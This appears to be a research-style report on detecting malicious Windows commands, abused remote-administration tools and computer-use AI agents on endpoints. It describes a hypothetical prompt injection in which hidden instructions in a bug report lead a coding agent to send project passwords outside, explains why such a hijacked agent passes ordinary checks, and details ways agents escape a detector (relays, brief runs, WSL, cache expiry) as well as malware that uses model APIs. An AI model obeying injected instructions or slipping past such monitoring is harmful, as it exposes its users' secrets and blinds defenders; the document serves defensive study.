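The validation scores are much higher partly because attacks are rare in that set, which makes accuracy misleading. The published rates imply that about 66 of its 1,058 commands were malicious. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 93.8%, and one that missed half the attacks but made no other mistakes would have scored 96.9%. LOLWTC, an earlier detector built for these attacks, scored 93.83% on validation data but only 52% on the balanced set, where guessing would score about 50%.

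Imbalance can also affect what a model learns. A model trained on 15 harmless commands for every attack can do well in training by usually answering "harmless". Shoeb and colleagues counteracted this when training SENTINEL by giving errors on attacks about 15 times as much weight as errors on harmless commands.

They blame imbalance for the older models' failure, but imbalance can't be the whole explanation. BERT's score of 99.29% means about 8 errors in the validation set. Even if every error was a missed attack, BERT would still have caught about 58 of the 66 attacks, or 88%. It caught 58% of the Volt Typhoon commands, so those must also have been harder to recognise.

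The matching is one likely reason. In an ordinary dataset, a model can learn that certain tools appear mostly in attacks, but in the matched set the same tools appear in both attacks and legitimate activity. The attacks also came from a group that the models had not seen in training.

The test is so small that one command changes a model's attack rate by two percentage points. Shoeb and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 92% for SENTINEL, with a 95% confidence interval from 84.8% to 96.5%. That interval assumes 100 independent commands, but they say that many of the commands share templates, which makes them equivalent to only about 50 independent ones. With 50, the interval would run from about 81% to 98%.

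The false-positive rate is even less certain. Five errors in 50 commands are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 22%, even if all 50 commands were independent. Also, 24% of the malicious commands resembled LOLBAS examples in the training data, which may have made the test easier. SENTINEL's lead over BERT in catching attacks is too large to dismiss as chance, but the exact figure of 94% isn't very reliable.

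Matched examples can also help in training. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes both malicious and legitimate commands for the same Windows programs, so that a detector can't rely on the program's name. Generating commands addresses the shortage of real attack examples, but the labels are doubtful. In one example, the model wrote a command that opened a shortcut in a public documents folder, and a checking step confirmed it as malicious because it looked highly suspicious, although no attack had taken place. A detector trained on such labels learns which commands look odd, and legitimate agents write many odd-looking commands.

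### What order and context add

A model that reads one command at a time can't use what came before it. Shoeb and colleagues illustrate the problem with four Windows commands in an order that mirrors Volt Typhoon's work:

```
whoami
net user
reg query
ntdsutil
```

The first prints the name of the current account, the second lists user accounts, the third reads Windows settings, and the fourth maintains the database that contains everyone's passwords. A technician might have a good reason to run any of them.

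In this order, the commands look like the work of someone who finds out which account they are using, who else has an account and how the machine is set up, and then goes after the passwords. A regular administrator would probably already know the first three things. If ntdsutil came first and whoami last, the same commands could easily belong to a backup script that records which account it ran under.

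A new administrator who has inherited an undocumented server might run all four in the suspicious order, so order alone doesn't identify an attacker. The surrounding records can help tell the two apart. For ntdsutil, CISA recommends checking the full command line, the files created, access to NTDS.dit, the use of special privileges, recent logins and network transfers.

If the usual backup account runs ntdsutil to copy the database at the usual time and nothing leaves the network, this is probably a backup. The same command is probably theft if the account logged in from an unfamiliar address ten minutes earlier and a large upload follows.

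The parent process also provides context. According to the guide, whoami might not deserve an alert by itself, but it does deserve investigation when Word or Excel starts it. Office programs have little reason to check which account they are running under, but malicious documents often run this check.

The argument for using sequences is stronger than the experimental evidence for it. When Shoeb and colleagues removed the component that compares commands, SENTINEL's accuracy on the Volt Typhoon set fell by only two percentage points, or about two commands. But this was a weak test, because they had only 355 malicious sequences for training and took the test commands from written reports instead of recording whole intrusions. The component also used a one-hour window, so it could not connect two thefts of the same password file months apart.

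### Which lessons apply to agents

Shoeb and colleagues did not test agents' commands separately, so SENTINEL's false-positive rate could be higher or lower on a machine where an agent works. The reasoning behind their test is more useful here than the score. Researchers would need to compare a hijacked agent's commands with a sound agent's use of the same tools to find out whether a detector can recognise the hijacked one.

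The target of a command remains good evidence of whether the command is malicious, whoever runs it. A coding task rarely requires copying NTDS.dit, so doing so should raise the same alarm whether an agent or a person does it. The target can also suggest that an agent's command is legitimate, as it did when Codex used certutil to try to download the official Python installer.

The machine's role also helps an analyst judge whether activity is suspicious. An analyst can infer almost nothing from PowerShell running on a developer's laptop, but few companies would have a reason to run a coding agent on a domain controller. CISA advises that domain administrators log in only to domain controllers, which also keeps their credentials off the laptops where agents run.

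The order of commands still helps, but defenders need to interpret it differently for an agent. An agent may have to start a task by finding out which account it is using and what software the machine has. The first three commands in the example are therefore weaker evidence against an agent than against an experienced administrator, and what comes next matters more. An agent that goes on to build the project is probably doing its job, but one that starts collecting passwords needs investigating. A window of five commands may also be too short for an agent that runs hundreds in a session.

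Command-line activity on a business user's account is now much weaker evidence of compromise than older guidance assumes. The joint guide advises defenders to compare an account's activity with its owner's normal behaviour, because a typical business user "will never open a command prompt or run ipconfig", a command that shows network settings, whereas an intruder using the account might. But if an accountant asks an agent to fix a broken spreadsheet import, the agent may run PowerShell under the accountant's account all afternoon. A defender who sees the resulting alert could mistake the agent for an intruder because the accountant didn't type the commands.

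Trying another method after being blocked is also a much weaker sign of a human intruder than it used to be. CISA quotes industry reports that Volt Typhoon's operators "adjust and repeat" their commands, and Codex has done the same. An analyst can still check what the agent was trying to reach, since several attempts to download the same installer are less worrying than several attempts to open a password store.

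The advice on automated tools is also harder to apply to agents. Defenders can expect a vulnerability scanner to visit the same machines at the same hour each week. But Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by many of the agencies behind the 2024 guide, warns that agents may chain tools together in sequences nobody anticipated. It adds that an attacker working through a trusted agent's identity can produce logs that look legitimate, and that detection models tuned to normal behaviour may miss the deception.

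A July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still recommends anomaly alerts, together with a way to halt an agent. A company that can't predict an agent's next command can also limit which machines, accounts and tools the agent may use. If it blocks ntdsutil on its laptops, any attempt to run the program there is worth investigating, whether it came from the user, an agent or an intruder. It can't block PowerShell or Python on a developer's machine, because a coding agent needs them for its ordinary work.

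## What do remote-administration tools and their abuse teach?

Remote monitoring and management (RMM) tools are legitimate programs that administrators use to control computers remotely. An intruder can do part of an attack with built-in programs such as PowerShell and certutil, but nearly all of it with an RMM tool, which can open a command line, show the desktop, transfer files and restart itself after a reboot. People have argued since the 1990s about what separates such a tool from a trojan, and much of that argument applies to computer-use agents.

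### The dispute over Back Orifice 2000

In July 1999, the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow announced Back Orifice 2000, a free program for controlling Windows computers remotely. Jackson (1999), in *Organizations use hacker tools to find weaknesses*, reported that several security companies called it a Trojan horse, while the group described it as a wake-up call.

Two days before the program's expected release, Microsoft (1999) published an interview with Jason Garms, its lead product manager for Windows NT security. He conceded that what an attacker could do with the program was "little different from what legitimate remote-control software can do", but objected that it hid from the user, installed itself without a prompt or warning, and came from people who meant harm. Microsoft had not yet obtained a copy, so he was judging mainly by the previous year's version.

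The Cult of the Dead Cow replied on 19 July with a press release, *Don't Worry Windows Users, Everything Will BO2K*. It pointed out that the stealth mode was optional and off by default, and that Microsoft sold a product with nearly the same option, Systems Management Server (SMS), which companies used to manage their Windows computers. According to a Microsoft document, administrators could set up SMS so that a user never saw or heard any sign of a remote session. Microsoft had made SMS this flexible because customers asked, and told administrators to consider company policy and local law. The group challenged Microsoft to recall SMS and urged antivirus companies to start detecting it.

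The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a stealth option makes a program malicious, but it doesn't show that people used the two programs in the same way. A company that bought SMS would normally install it on its own computers, whereas anyone could email Back Orifice 2000 to a stranger. But a company could have managed its own machines with Back Orifice 2000, and an intruder who took over an SMS server could have spied on a whole company. Both sides were arguing about products, but a defender needs to know who installed a particular copy, on whose computer and with whose agreement.

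### What prosecutors used as evidence

American prosecutors later had to decide when the maker of such a program is a criminal. Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas wrote NanoCore and sold it on Hackforums, an English-language hacking forum. Colton Grubbs of Kentucky sold LuminosityLink on the same forum for about $40. It was advertised as a tool for system administrators, according to CyberScoop's *LuminosityLink malware author pleads guilty*.

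Selling remote-control software is legal in the United States. When Krebs on Security (2017) covered the NanoCore indictment, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not think the indictment treated selling such a tool as a crime. The lawyer thought the case would depend on intent, and on who knew what and when. Huddleston, NanoCore's developer, said he had cancelled the licences of customers who boasted about using it illegally. He also complained of a double standard, because hackers had misused the commercial tools TeamViewer and VNC for years without the FBI raiding the companies behind them.

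He changed his plea to guilty after prosecutors produced Skype logs showing that he routinely helped buyers work out how to compromise computers secretly (Krebs on Security, 2018). He also ran a licensing service through which another programmer distributed a keylogger to 3,000 people, who infected 16,000 computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* records that he admitted that he intended malicious use and was sentenced to 33 months in prison.

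The evidence against Grubbs was similar. SiliconANGLE reports that he gave customers free support, including private replies to questions about controlling victims' computers without authorisation or detection. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer Intrusion Crimes* reports that he admitted selling the program to more than 6,000 people and knowing that some would use it without their victims' knowledge or consent.

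When Grubbs learned that the FBI was about to search his apartment, he removed his hard drives and hid a phone and a debit card. Three days later he moved more than 114 bitcoin. This led to a separate charge of removing property to prevent its seizure. His messages to customers are stronger evidence of what LuminosityLink was for than this concealment, because they show him helping people break in. Both men pleaded guilty, so no jury decided how much knowledge or help would have been enough to convict.

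Little of this evidence was on the victims' computers. No sensor there could have recorded the seller's Skype conversations. An analyst could have found the keylogger, which inserted its code into almost every running process, something few administrators would need. CyberScoop reported that researchers at the security company Proofpoint had described this behavior in 2015.

You also can't tell what a particular copy is doing from its maker's intentions. Somebody could have bought NanoCore to manage their own computers, although this would have been unwise. Krebs on Security notes that the author of Blackshades, another trojan sold on Hackforums, built in a backdoor that let him take over any machine running it.

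### Four conditions for legitimate control

These disputes suggest four conditions that remote control should meet to be legitimate:

- Consent: someone entitled to decide for the computer has agreed, and understood what they were agreeing to.
- Disclosure: the people who use the computer can find out that others may control it.
- An accountable operator: a known person or organisation answers for what happens in the session.
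- Authorised scope: the operator stays within the purpose for which they received access.

Each condition has cases in which a defender could easily misjudge it.

People can be tricked into consenting. CISA's *Protecting Against Malicious Use of Remote Monitoring and Management Software* (2023) describes criminals who posed as a help desk and persuaded US federal employees to let them connect. The victims knew someone was controlling the computer, but not who or why. An employee also can't usually consent on behalf of the employer that owns the machine, while an employer may manage its laptops without asking the employee each time. Microsoft's *Remote Tools (Securing SMS Features)* warned administrators not to consider the "Ask For Permission" setting in SMS adequate security.

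Users can't always judge whether a remote session is legitimate by whether it is visible. An SMS session with no visible sign could be lawful if the company had told its staff about the practice and local law allowed it, while the fake help desk worked in full view of its victims.

An operator with a valid account may still not be accountable. Killam and Brook, in *The dual-use dilemma*, describe attackers who sign up for free trials of RMM products with throwaway email addresses, so the vendor has a customer account but no real name. A stolen account is worse because the attacker's activity is logged under the name of a real technician who did nothing wrong. The risk is greatest at managed service providers, which run other companies' IT. Blackpoint Cyber's *2026 Annual Threat Report* (2026) warns that a single technician's account can give access to the networks of dozens or hundreds of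 clients.

Purpose usually determines the scope of permission. A technician allowed to fix a printer exceeds that permission by reading the payroll files, even if the RMM tool allows both. It is harder to say who can authorise access that the computer's owner would refuse. Huntress' *RMM Abuse Is Up 277%* describes how a fraud team from AnyDesk, which makes remote-access software, used ScreenConnect, another company's RMM tool, to get inside a scam call centre. The team watched a 90-minute call, shut down the scammers' dialling system and phoned the victim before any money moved. The team was identifiable and its purpose was good, but the computers' owners had not consented to the session or been told about it. At another scam centre, the team worked with law enforcement, which can sometimes authorise access that an owner would refuse.

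### How attackers abuse genuine tools

Attackers may trick someone into opening an RMM tool, bring one into a network themselves, or take over one that the organisation already uses.

The criminals in CISA's advisory posed as a help desk and tricked federal employees into downloading remote-access software. From at least June 2022, they sent emails with a link or phone number that led victims to a website, which downloaded a program. That program fetched AnyDesk or ScreenConnect from a second site, already configured to connect to the criminals' server. The criminals then asked the victim to log in to a bank account, altered the balance shown on the screen to make it look as if they had refunded too much, and asked for the excess back.

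The criminals used portable copies, which run without installation or administrator rights and can get past a control that only blocks installing software. CISA adds that RMM software generally doesn't set off antivirus products. In October 2022, four months after the earliest email it identified, the agency discovered the campaign by re-examining traffic records. It first found signs of the campaign on two federal networks, and then on many more.

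Ransomware groups can gain initial remote access without supplying any software, because Windows includes a remote-help program called Quick Assist. Killam and Brook explain that the attackers flood an organisation with junk email, then contact a user through Microsoft Teams, posing as people who can fix the problem. The user starts a Quick Assist session, and while the attackers pretend to set up spam filters, they install a more permanent way in. Where a company has blocked Quick Assist, the attackers have switched to similar products.

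Attackers who already have access can install their own remote-administration tool. Cisco Talos (2026) investigated an attack where the Sinobi ransomware group installed an altered copy of MeshAgent, part of an open-source remote management platform. It ran as a Windows service with the highest privileges and sent encrypted traffic to the group's server. Nobody noticed it for about three days, before the group encrypted computers across the whole network. A file check might have caught it, because an altered program no longer matches the official one. The same check would have been less likely to catch a second group's tool, an apparently ordinary copy of Zoho Assist that gives control of a computer even when no user is logged in.

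Attackers often use one remote-administration tool to install another. In a case from Blackpoint Cyber, a user opened a FleetDeck installer disguised as an invoice. FleetDeck, an RMM tool that few companies use, then installed ScreenConnect from a suspicious domain. An analyst might remove FleetDeck but leave ScreenConnect in place, especially if the company's IT provider also uses ScreenConnect.

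An attacker can also take over a tool that an organisation has approved. In July 2021, criminals exploited flaws in Kaseya VSA, an RMM product, to install ransomware on computers that managed service providers looked after for other businesses. In 2025, ransomware groups reached businesses through unpatched servers running SimpleHelp, a similar product. Huntress' *Rogue RMMs* reports an increase in compromised ScreenConnect installations at the end of September 2025.

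The Kaseya attack is the hardest of these for an endpoint sensor to recognise. The businesses' IT providers had chosen the tool, it received commands from its usual server, and the attack used it to install software on many machines at once, which is partly why administrators buy such tools. The attack violated the authorised scope because nobody had approved that particular software.

### How common the abuse is

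Security companies agree that RMM abuse is common, but their percentages depend heavily on which incidents they count. Huntress (2026) analysed telemetry from more than 230,000 organisations, and Blackpoint Cyber published two figures for the same year.

| Source | Share involving RMM abuse | Which incidents | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntress | 24% | All that it observed | 2025 |
| Huntress | Almost 40% | Those that its response team investigates | 2026 |
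| Blackpoint Cyber | 30.3% | "Identifiable" incidents | 2025 |
| Blackpoint Cyber | 13% | All that its analysts triaged | 2025 |

If both of Blackpoint's percentages count the same cases, its "identifiable" incidents were about 43% of the total. The lower of the two percentages is the better guide to how much of an analyst's work involves these tools. Huntress' response team probably sees them in a higher share of incidents than the company as a whole does, because the team handles a selected group of incidents.

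Channel Dive reports that Huntress' overall share was only 7% in 2024. Huntress puts the annual increase at 277%, which is somewhat more than a rise from 7% to 24%, though rounding or a growing total could explain the difference. Its detections of remote access trojans fell by 20% over the same year. This suggests that some attackers have replaced trojans with commercial products. If so, defenders who look only for known malware will miss more intrusions than before.

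The companies also disagree about which tool attackers prefer. ScreenConnect appeared in 71.5% of Blackpoint Cyber's rogue RMM incidents and AnyDesk in 9.6%, and Red Canary's *Intelligence Insights* (2026) ranked ScreenConnect as its most prevalent threat in January. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, names AnyDesk as the most abused remote-access tool. The three companies serve different customers, so each ranking may be right for that company's customers. Killam and Brook count nearly 300 RMM tools, so a detector for any single product would be a poor defence.

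All these companies sell detection services and benefit when customers worry about the problem. Their figures are also drawn from incidents, so they can't show how likely an RMM session is to be malicious.

### What defenders check

A genuine RMM tool passes a signature check even when an attacker is using it, so Killam and Brook advise analysts to ask whether the behaviour is authorised instead of whether the file is malicious. In practice, this means looking for records that indicate consent, an accountable operator and a legitimate purpose.

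The account or server that controls the tool is often the most useful evidence. ScreenConnect's command line often contains the address of the controlling server, and Atera's contains an account identifier. NetSupport Manager keeps the address in a configuration file, and PDQ Connect keeps a key in its own file. A company can compare these details with those of its own installation. The network address alone often isn't enough, because many products send every user's traffic through the vendor's servers. Killam and Brook consider a copy of ScreenConnect almost certainly malicious if it connects to a domain registered within the last 30 days.

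The install path can also expose a rogue copy. Attackers often put NetSupport Manager in a public folder or one with a garbled name, where its maker's installer would not put it. But this check catches only careless or constrained attackers. Huntress points out that an approved copy and a rogue one can come from the same installer and end up in the same place.

Analysts also look at how the tool arrived and where its operator connected from. A download from a phishing page is a bad sign, but a tool launched from Outlook may be harmless because IT staff often email support links. The process tree may not link the download to what followed, because installations that go through the Windows Installer service continue in a separate tree. CISA recommends allowing RMM sessions only through approved channels such as the company's VPN, which gives legitimate sessions a known origin. But Blackpoint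 Cyber found VPN abuse in 33% of its identifiable incidents, so a connection from the VPN doesn't prove that an employee made it.

An attacker may also start using the tool long after it is installed. Huntress describes a case in which a user clicked on a ScreenConnect lure in February and the attacker did not sign in until July. The attacker then opened the user's browser, created inbox rules and sent spam, which finally raised an alert. Cisco Talos recommends keeping logs for at least 90 days, but logs kept for only 90 days would no longer have included this installation.

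A matching support request can show why a technician connected. The analyst should look for it in the help desk's records rather than ask the user, who may be sincerely mistaken. A victim of the Quick Assist trick, for example, had a real problem with junk email and accepted help with it.

A case from Blackpoint Cyber shows how well these checks work together. A fake CAPTCHA page led a user to run a command that downloaded a script. The script unpacked NetSupport Manager into the user's AppData folder and set it to start at every login. NetSupport Manager is a real remote-access product, but this copy came by script from an attacker's server and sat in an unusual folder. IT departments don't normally install software this way, and a help desk would have had no matching request.

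All four checks require the company to know which tools, accounts and servers are its own. CISA therefore advises companies to list the remote-access tools on their networks and block the rest, including portable copies. Red Canary's *Remote monitoring and management tools* gives similar advice but notes that strict lists are hard to maintain. It also says that detection becomes much harder when attackers abuse a permitted tool, because they can imitate an administrator's daily work.

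### The same checks on an agent

Each check has an equivalent for computer-use agents. These equivalents would expose an attacker who installed a genuine agent on a victim's machine and signed it in to the attacker's account, much as the original checks expose a rogue copy of ScreenConnect. They would also help identify a fake claude.exe in a downloads folder, but they do much less against prompt injection.

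| Check | RMM tool | Computer-use agent | Why a hijacked agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed program | The vendor's genuine software | The developer's genuine software | The attacker has not changed the program |
| Controlling account or server | The company's own RMM account or server | The company's account with its approved model provider | The agent is still signed in to that account |
| Install path | The folder that the IT department uses | The folder that the approved installer uses | The attacker has installed nothing |
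| Session's origin | A known technician on an approved connection | A known user on their own computer | The user really did start the session |
| Matching request | A help desk ticket | The user's prompt or an assigned task | The user really did ask for the work |

Suppose a developer asks an approved coding agent to fix a bug a customer reported. The report contains hidden instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent follows them. The program is genuine and in its usual folder, the account belongs to the company, and the developer started the agent a minute earlier. There is also a matching request from the developer, but the bug report behind it carried the attack.

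An attacker who abuses an RMM tool usually has to bring in a program, open an account, run a server, exploit a flaw or log in as somebody else, and any of these may leave a record that a defender can find. An attacker who plants a prompt in something an agent reads may not need to do any of them on the victim's side. The agent is then like an honest technician who follows a forged work order. If the agent had a separate account, a defender could tell that the agent sent the passwords and not the developer, but could not tell from this that the instruction came from an outsider.

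Under the four conditions for legitimate control, the company has consented to the agent, the developer knows it is running, and both are easy to identify, but the agent has exceeded its authorised scope. A check that only confirms that a request exists can't detect this. The analyst has to compare the agent's actions with what the request says, and a prompt often describes the task more fully than a help desk ticket that says "laptop slow".

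## Can the pattern of processes and connections identify an agent?

A defender can compare an agent's actions with its user's request only after recognising that the program is an agent. Commercial coding assistants have installers, product names and signatures, but an employee's homemade agent may be a short Python script that appears in the process tree as python.exe. An agent typically exchanges messages with a remote service and runs commands in between, but Canale and Soulis argue that this pattern isn't enough to identify one, because ordinary automation produces it too.

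### The behavioural-twin argument

Canale and Soulis divide what a sensor can observe about a running program p into two parts:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

The first part, β (beta), is the program's behaviour. It covers the shape of the process tree, the kinds of process in it, changes to files, and the number, timing and volume of network connections. The second part, ι (iota), is identity, which is any text that names a particular program or service, such as a product name, a signer or a web domain. Generic names like python.exe and cmd.exe count as behaviour, because they show what kind of program is running but not which product it is.

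Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Suppose that a detector f uses only behaviour. Its verdict is then some function g of β, so it must give both programs the same verdict:

f(a) = g(β(a)) = g(β(b)) = f(b)

If an agent and another program produce the same pattern of processes and connections, a detector that uses only that pattern will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the other program. More training data won't change this, and neither will replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a score, because both programs get the same score and no threshold can separate them.

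Canale and Soulis built such a pair for their experiment:

| | Agent | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Program | A Python script | The same script |
| Shell | Keeps cmd.exe open and sends it a harmless command at each poll | The same |
| Connection | Polls a web service every five seconds over an encrypted connection | The same |
| Remote service | Anthropic's model service | PyPI, the public index of Python packages |

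The only relevant difference is in the last row, which belongs to ι. A detector that ignores that row has no basis for flagging only one of the scripts.

Canale and Soulis call their own statement trivial. Its practical importance depends on how often real programs come close to being twins. Many do on a developer's computer. For example, npm install, the usual command for adding JavaScript packages to a project, downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs installation scripts through a shell. If ten programs on a laptop share a pattern and only one is an agent, a rule based on the pattern must flag all ten to catch the agent, so its precision on those programs is 10%.

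### Could timing separate them?

The argument applies only to features that twins share, and a real agent may differ from real automation in ways that a simple rule does not cover. A model often streams its answer in small pieces, while a package index sends a finished file. An agent also tends to run its next command soon after the model's answer ends. Canale and Soulis count both features as behaviour and accept that a detector might use them.

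Encrypted traffic can reveal which language model a program is using. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten language models. Using only the sizes, directions and times of the encrypted packets, a classifier identified the right model with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, which is the average of its success rates on the ten models. Most of the identifying information was in the bursts in which answers arrived. But every recording came from one of the ten models, so the test didn't measure whether the classifier could tell language model traffic from other traffic. In a separate test, adding instructions around the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

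*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) describes a classifier that used similar data to tell 50 agents apart. It reached an F1 score of 0.866, which combines precision with the true-positive rate, and still did well when agents it had not seen in training were added. Again, the classifier was distinguishing agents from other agents, not from build tools or administrators' scripts.

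*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students and found that typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the students and from each other. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. An ordinary script can do both, so these habits are better evidence that a visitor isn't human than that a model is in control.

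*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) comes closest to a test on closely matched programs. People, scripts and agents carried out the same tasks on a shopping site, and some of the scripts used the same browser tools as the agents. The median gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents and 0.4 seconds for scripts, presumably because the agents had to wait for their models. Four classifiers that used 40 features of each visit had an average accuracy of 95.8%. One made no mistakes, but two others labelled about 13% of the scripts' visits as agent visits.

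This is encouraging for behavioural detection, but Xu and Li tested only three agent programs. They held back one shopping task at a time for testing, but the same three agents appeared in the training and test data. The classifiers may therefore have learned to recognise those programs rather than agents in general. Xu and Li also warn that timing is easy to alter. A script that uses no model could still wait three seconds between requests.

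All four studies observed traffic on the network or at the website, not on the endpoint. Canale and Soulis leave it to future work to test timing and volume with real agents and real automation.

### What happened when researchers tested twins

Their own experiment tests a narrower claim, that rules based only on the process tree and the presence of connections fail on twins. They ran the following on one Windows laptop, five times each:

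- Twelve synthetic agents, written in Python, Node.js or PowerShell. Most polled a real model service with an invalid key and kept a shell open. The service answered with an error, so no model ever chose a command.
- Three AI components that were not agents. One loaded a file named like a library for running models, one offered tools for agents to use, and one called a model service but had no way to act on the answers.
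- Nine benign workloads. Three were twins of agents, five were ordinary developer tasks such as npm install, and one ran git, a program that tracks changes to code, over and over.

They compared four detectors. The signature detector looked for the file names of known AI products. The interpreter rule flagged any language interpreter, such as Python, that had an outgoing connection on port 443 (the usual port for encrypted web traffic) and a shell among its child or grandchild processes. The any-process rule applied the same test to all programs.

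The fourth was Agent Detector, which Canale and Soulis built. It looks up the remote service in a catalogue with 184 entries for AI services. If a process is connected to a model service and has a shell or interpreter among its children or grandchildren, it reports a probable agent. It also uses evidence such as settings that direct a program to a model service and network ports that local models commonly use.

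| Detector | Agents found | Benign workloads flagged | Precision | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | Undefined | 0% |
| Interpreter rule | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.69 | 75% |
| Any-process rule | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.71 | 83% |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 | 100% |

The table counts a detection if it occurred in most of the five runs. It leaves out the three AI components. Agent Detector reported all three, while each of the two behavioural rules flagged only the component that offered tools.

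Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins. This was inevitable once they had flagged the matching agents, so it confirms the argument but adds little to it. Their fourth false alarm, npm install, is more informative because nobody designed it to resemble an agent. On the same laptop, outside the scored tests, the any-process rule correctly flagged Claude Code, but it also flagged the code editor VS Code and explorer.exe, the program behind the Windows desktop.

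Both rules also missed an agent that controlled a browser instead of a shell. They missed another because it used a model on the same machine and so had no outside connection on port 443. The interpreter rule also missed a Node.js agent because the researchers had renamed its interpreter updater.exe.

The two precision figures depend heavily on how many twins the researchers included. The interpreter rule raised 13 alarms, 9 of them for agents, which gives a precision of 0.69. Without the twins, its precision would have been 9 out of 10, or 0.90. With ten twins instead of three, it would have been 9 out of 20, or 0.45. A company therefore can't use 0.69 to estimate how the rule would perform on its own computers.

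### Why the perfect score is misleading

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that Agent Detector's results are weaker than they look, because they corrected the program after seeing how it did on the same tests. An early version wrongly flagged the git workload because the workload had inherited a setting with the address of a model service. The next version missed four agents because it looked up domain names incorrectly. The researchers fixed both faults, so 5 of the 21 scored cases show only that the corrections worked and don't test the program on unfamiliar cases.

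The timing of the scans also favored detection. Agent Detector normally runs once an hour, but in each test it ran three times in roughly the first half-minute, when the agent had just connected. Even so, it found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. When the researchers repeated the tests with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents.

The scoring was generous in counting one intermittently connected agent as found because Agent Detector saw its connection to Anthropic. Agent Detector used the same kind of evidence to report the client that couldn't act on a model's answers. Such a connection shows that a program uses AI, but not that it is an agent.

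The small number of cases also makes the precision estimates highly uncertain. Their 95% confidence intervals are 0.74 to 1.00 for Agent Detector and 0.39 to 0.91 for the interpreter rule.

Canale and Soulis ran three further tests outside the scored set, and Agent Detector missed the agent in all of them. Including them would reduce its true-positive rate from 100% to 80%:

- One agent reached its model through an unknown relay, a service that passes on requests under a different domain name. The relay wasn't in the catalogue, so Agent Detector could not tell that a model was involved. Both behavioural rules flagged this agent, though they would also have flagged its twin.
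- Another ran for five seconds and had finished before the scan. Many homemade scripts are this brief.
- The third ran inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine that comes with Windows. The Windows lists of processes and connections didn't include it.

Agent Detector can also stop recognizing an agent that is still connected. Windows lists the IP address at the other end of a connection, but not the name of the service. Many model providers use content-delivery networks, whose addresses also serve unrelated websites, so the address alone doesn't identify the provider. Agent Detector therefore checks the DNS cache, where Windows temporarily stores recently looked-up domain names and their addresses. Once an entry expires, Agent Detector can no longer match the address to a name.

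The researchers kept 12 connections open for six minutes, three to each of four providers. After 295 seconds, Agent Detector could not identify the service behind any of them. OpenAI's cache entries lasted at most a minute, and Agent Detector failed to identify one of the three OpenAI connections at any point. An agent that keeps one connection open for an hour would usually escape an hourly scan. Anthropic is easier to recognise because its service has its own range of addresses, which Agent Detector can check without the cache.

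Even with Anthropic, an agent has to be connected when the scan runs to be detected. In a separate test, the researchers scanned for the intermittent agent 40 times at random intervals and found it 15 times (38%).

Continuous recording could catch short-lived agents and wouldn't depend on the cache. Sysmon can log each domain lookup with the process that made it, so a rule could flag any process that looks up a model service and then starts a shell. Canale and Soulis suggest this but didn't test it. Whoever writes the rule would still need to know the relay's name.

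*AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a system that could help with unknown relays. It reads a program's network traffic in unencrypted form on the computer itself and recognises exchanges with a language model, so in principle it would work whatever the service's name. But the security software has to read what programs send, which may include employees' prompts. Canale and Soulis deliberately designed Agent Detector not to read prompts or conversations.

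### Malware that contacts AI services

Identifying every connection to a model service would show a company which programs use such services, but not which ones it can trust, because malware can contact the services too.

Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes an intrusion that Microsoft's incident responders discovered in July 2025. The attackers had been in the victim's network for several months. Their backdoor, SesameOp, collected encrypted commands from the attackers' account on an OpenAI service for building custom assistants, ran them on the victim's computer and sent encrypted results back to the same account.

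One of the malicious components was named OpenAIAgent.Netapi64, but it was not an agent in the sense used here, because the attackers chose the commands and used OpenAI only to deliver them. OpenAI reviewed the account and found that it had not used any of the company's models.

On the endpoint, a backdoor like this can resemble an agent, since a process exchanges messages with OpenAI and commands run on the computer. If the process also started a shell, Agent Detector's rule could report it as a probable agent. Timing might help distinguish the two, because no model was writing the backdoor's messages piece by piece. But Canale and Soulis didn't test any malware, so this is a guess.

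The attackers had hidden malicious code in several Visual Studio programs, which are Microsoft tools for developers, on the victim's computers. Microsoft's investigators found the SesameOp backdoor by searching for other Visual Studio programs that had loaded unusual libraries.

Microsoft also published a search query that lists which programs contacted OpenAI's API, on how many computers and on how many days. At a company that uses many coding agents, the list would be long, but a developer utility with no AI features would still look odd on it. Malware running under python.exe would be harder to notice, because the query groups programs by file name and would combine it with all the legitimate Python scripts that call the API.

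Other malware does let a model choose its actions. *When command and control moves into model APIs* (Neely, 2026) summarises Cisco Talos' analysis of a Windows program that queries several commercial models for its next action and follows the most common answer. *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (TechSpot, 2026) identifies the program as CLOSEDQUORUM and the models as DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. The public sample contained dummy credentials, and Cisco Talos had not confirmed any use in a real attack.

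The model's choice can be quite limited. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes software for controlling a network of infected Windows computers. The software uses xAI's model Grok to choose from predefined actions that help keep the software on a machine.

Better timing features probably wouldn't separate programs like these from legitimate agents, because these programs also act on a model's answers and their traffic would show that sequence. A detector could correctly report both programs as agents, but, as with the agentic RATs described earlier, this would not show whether anyone had approved them.

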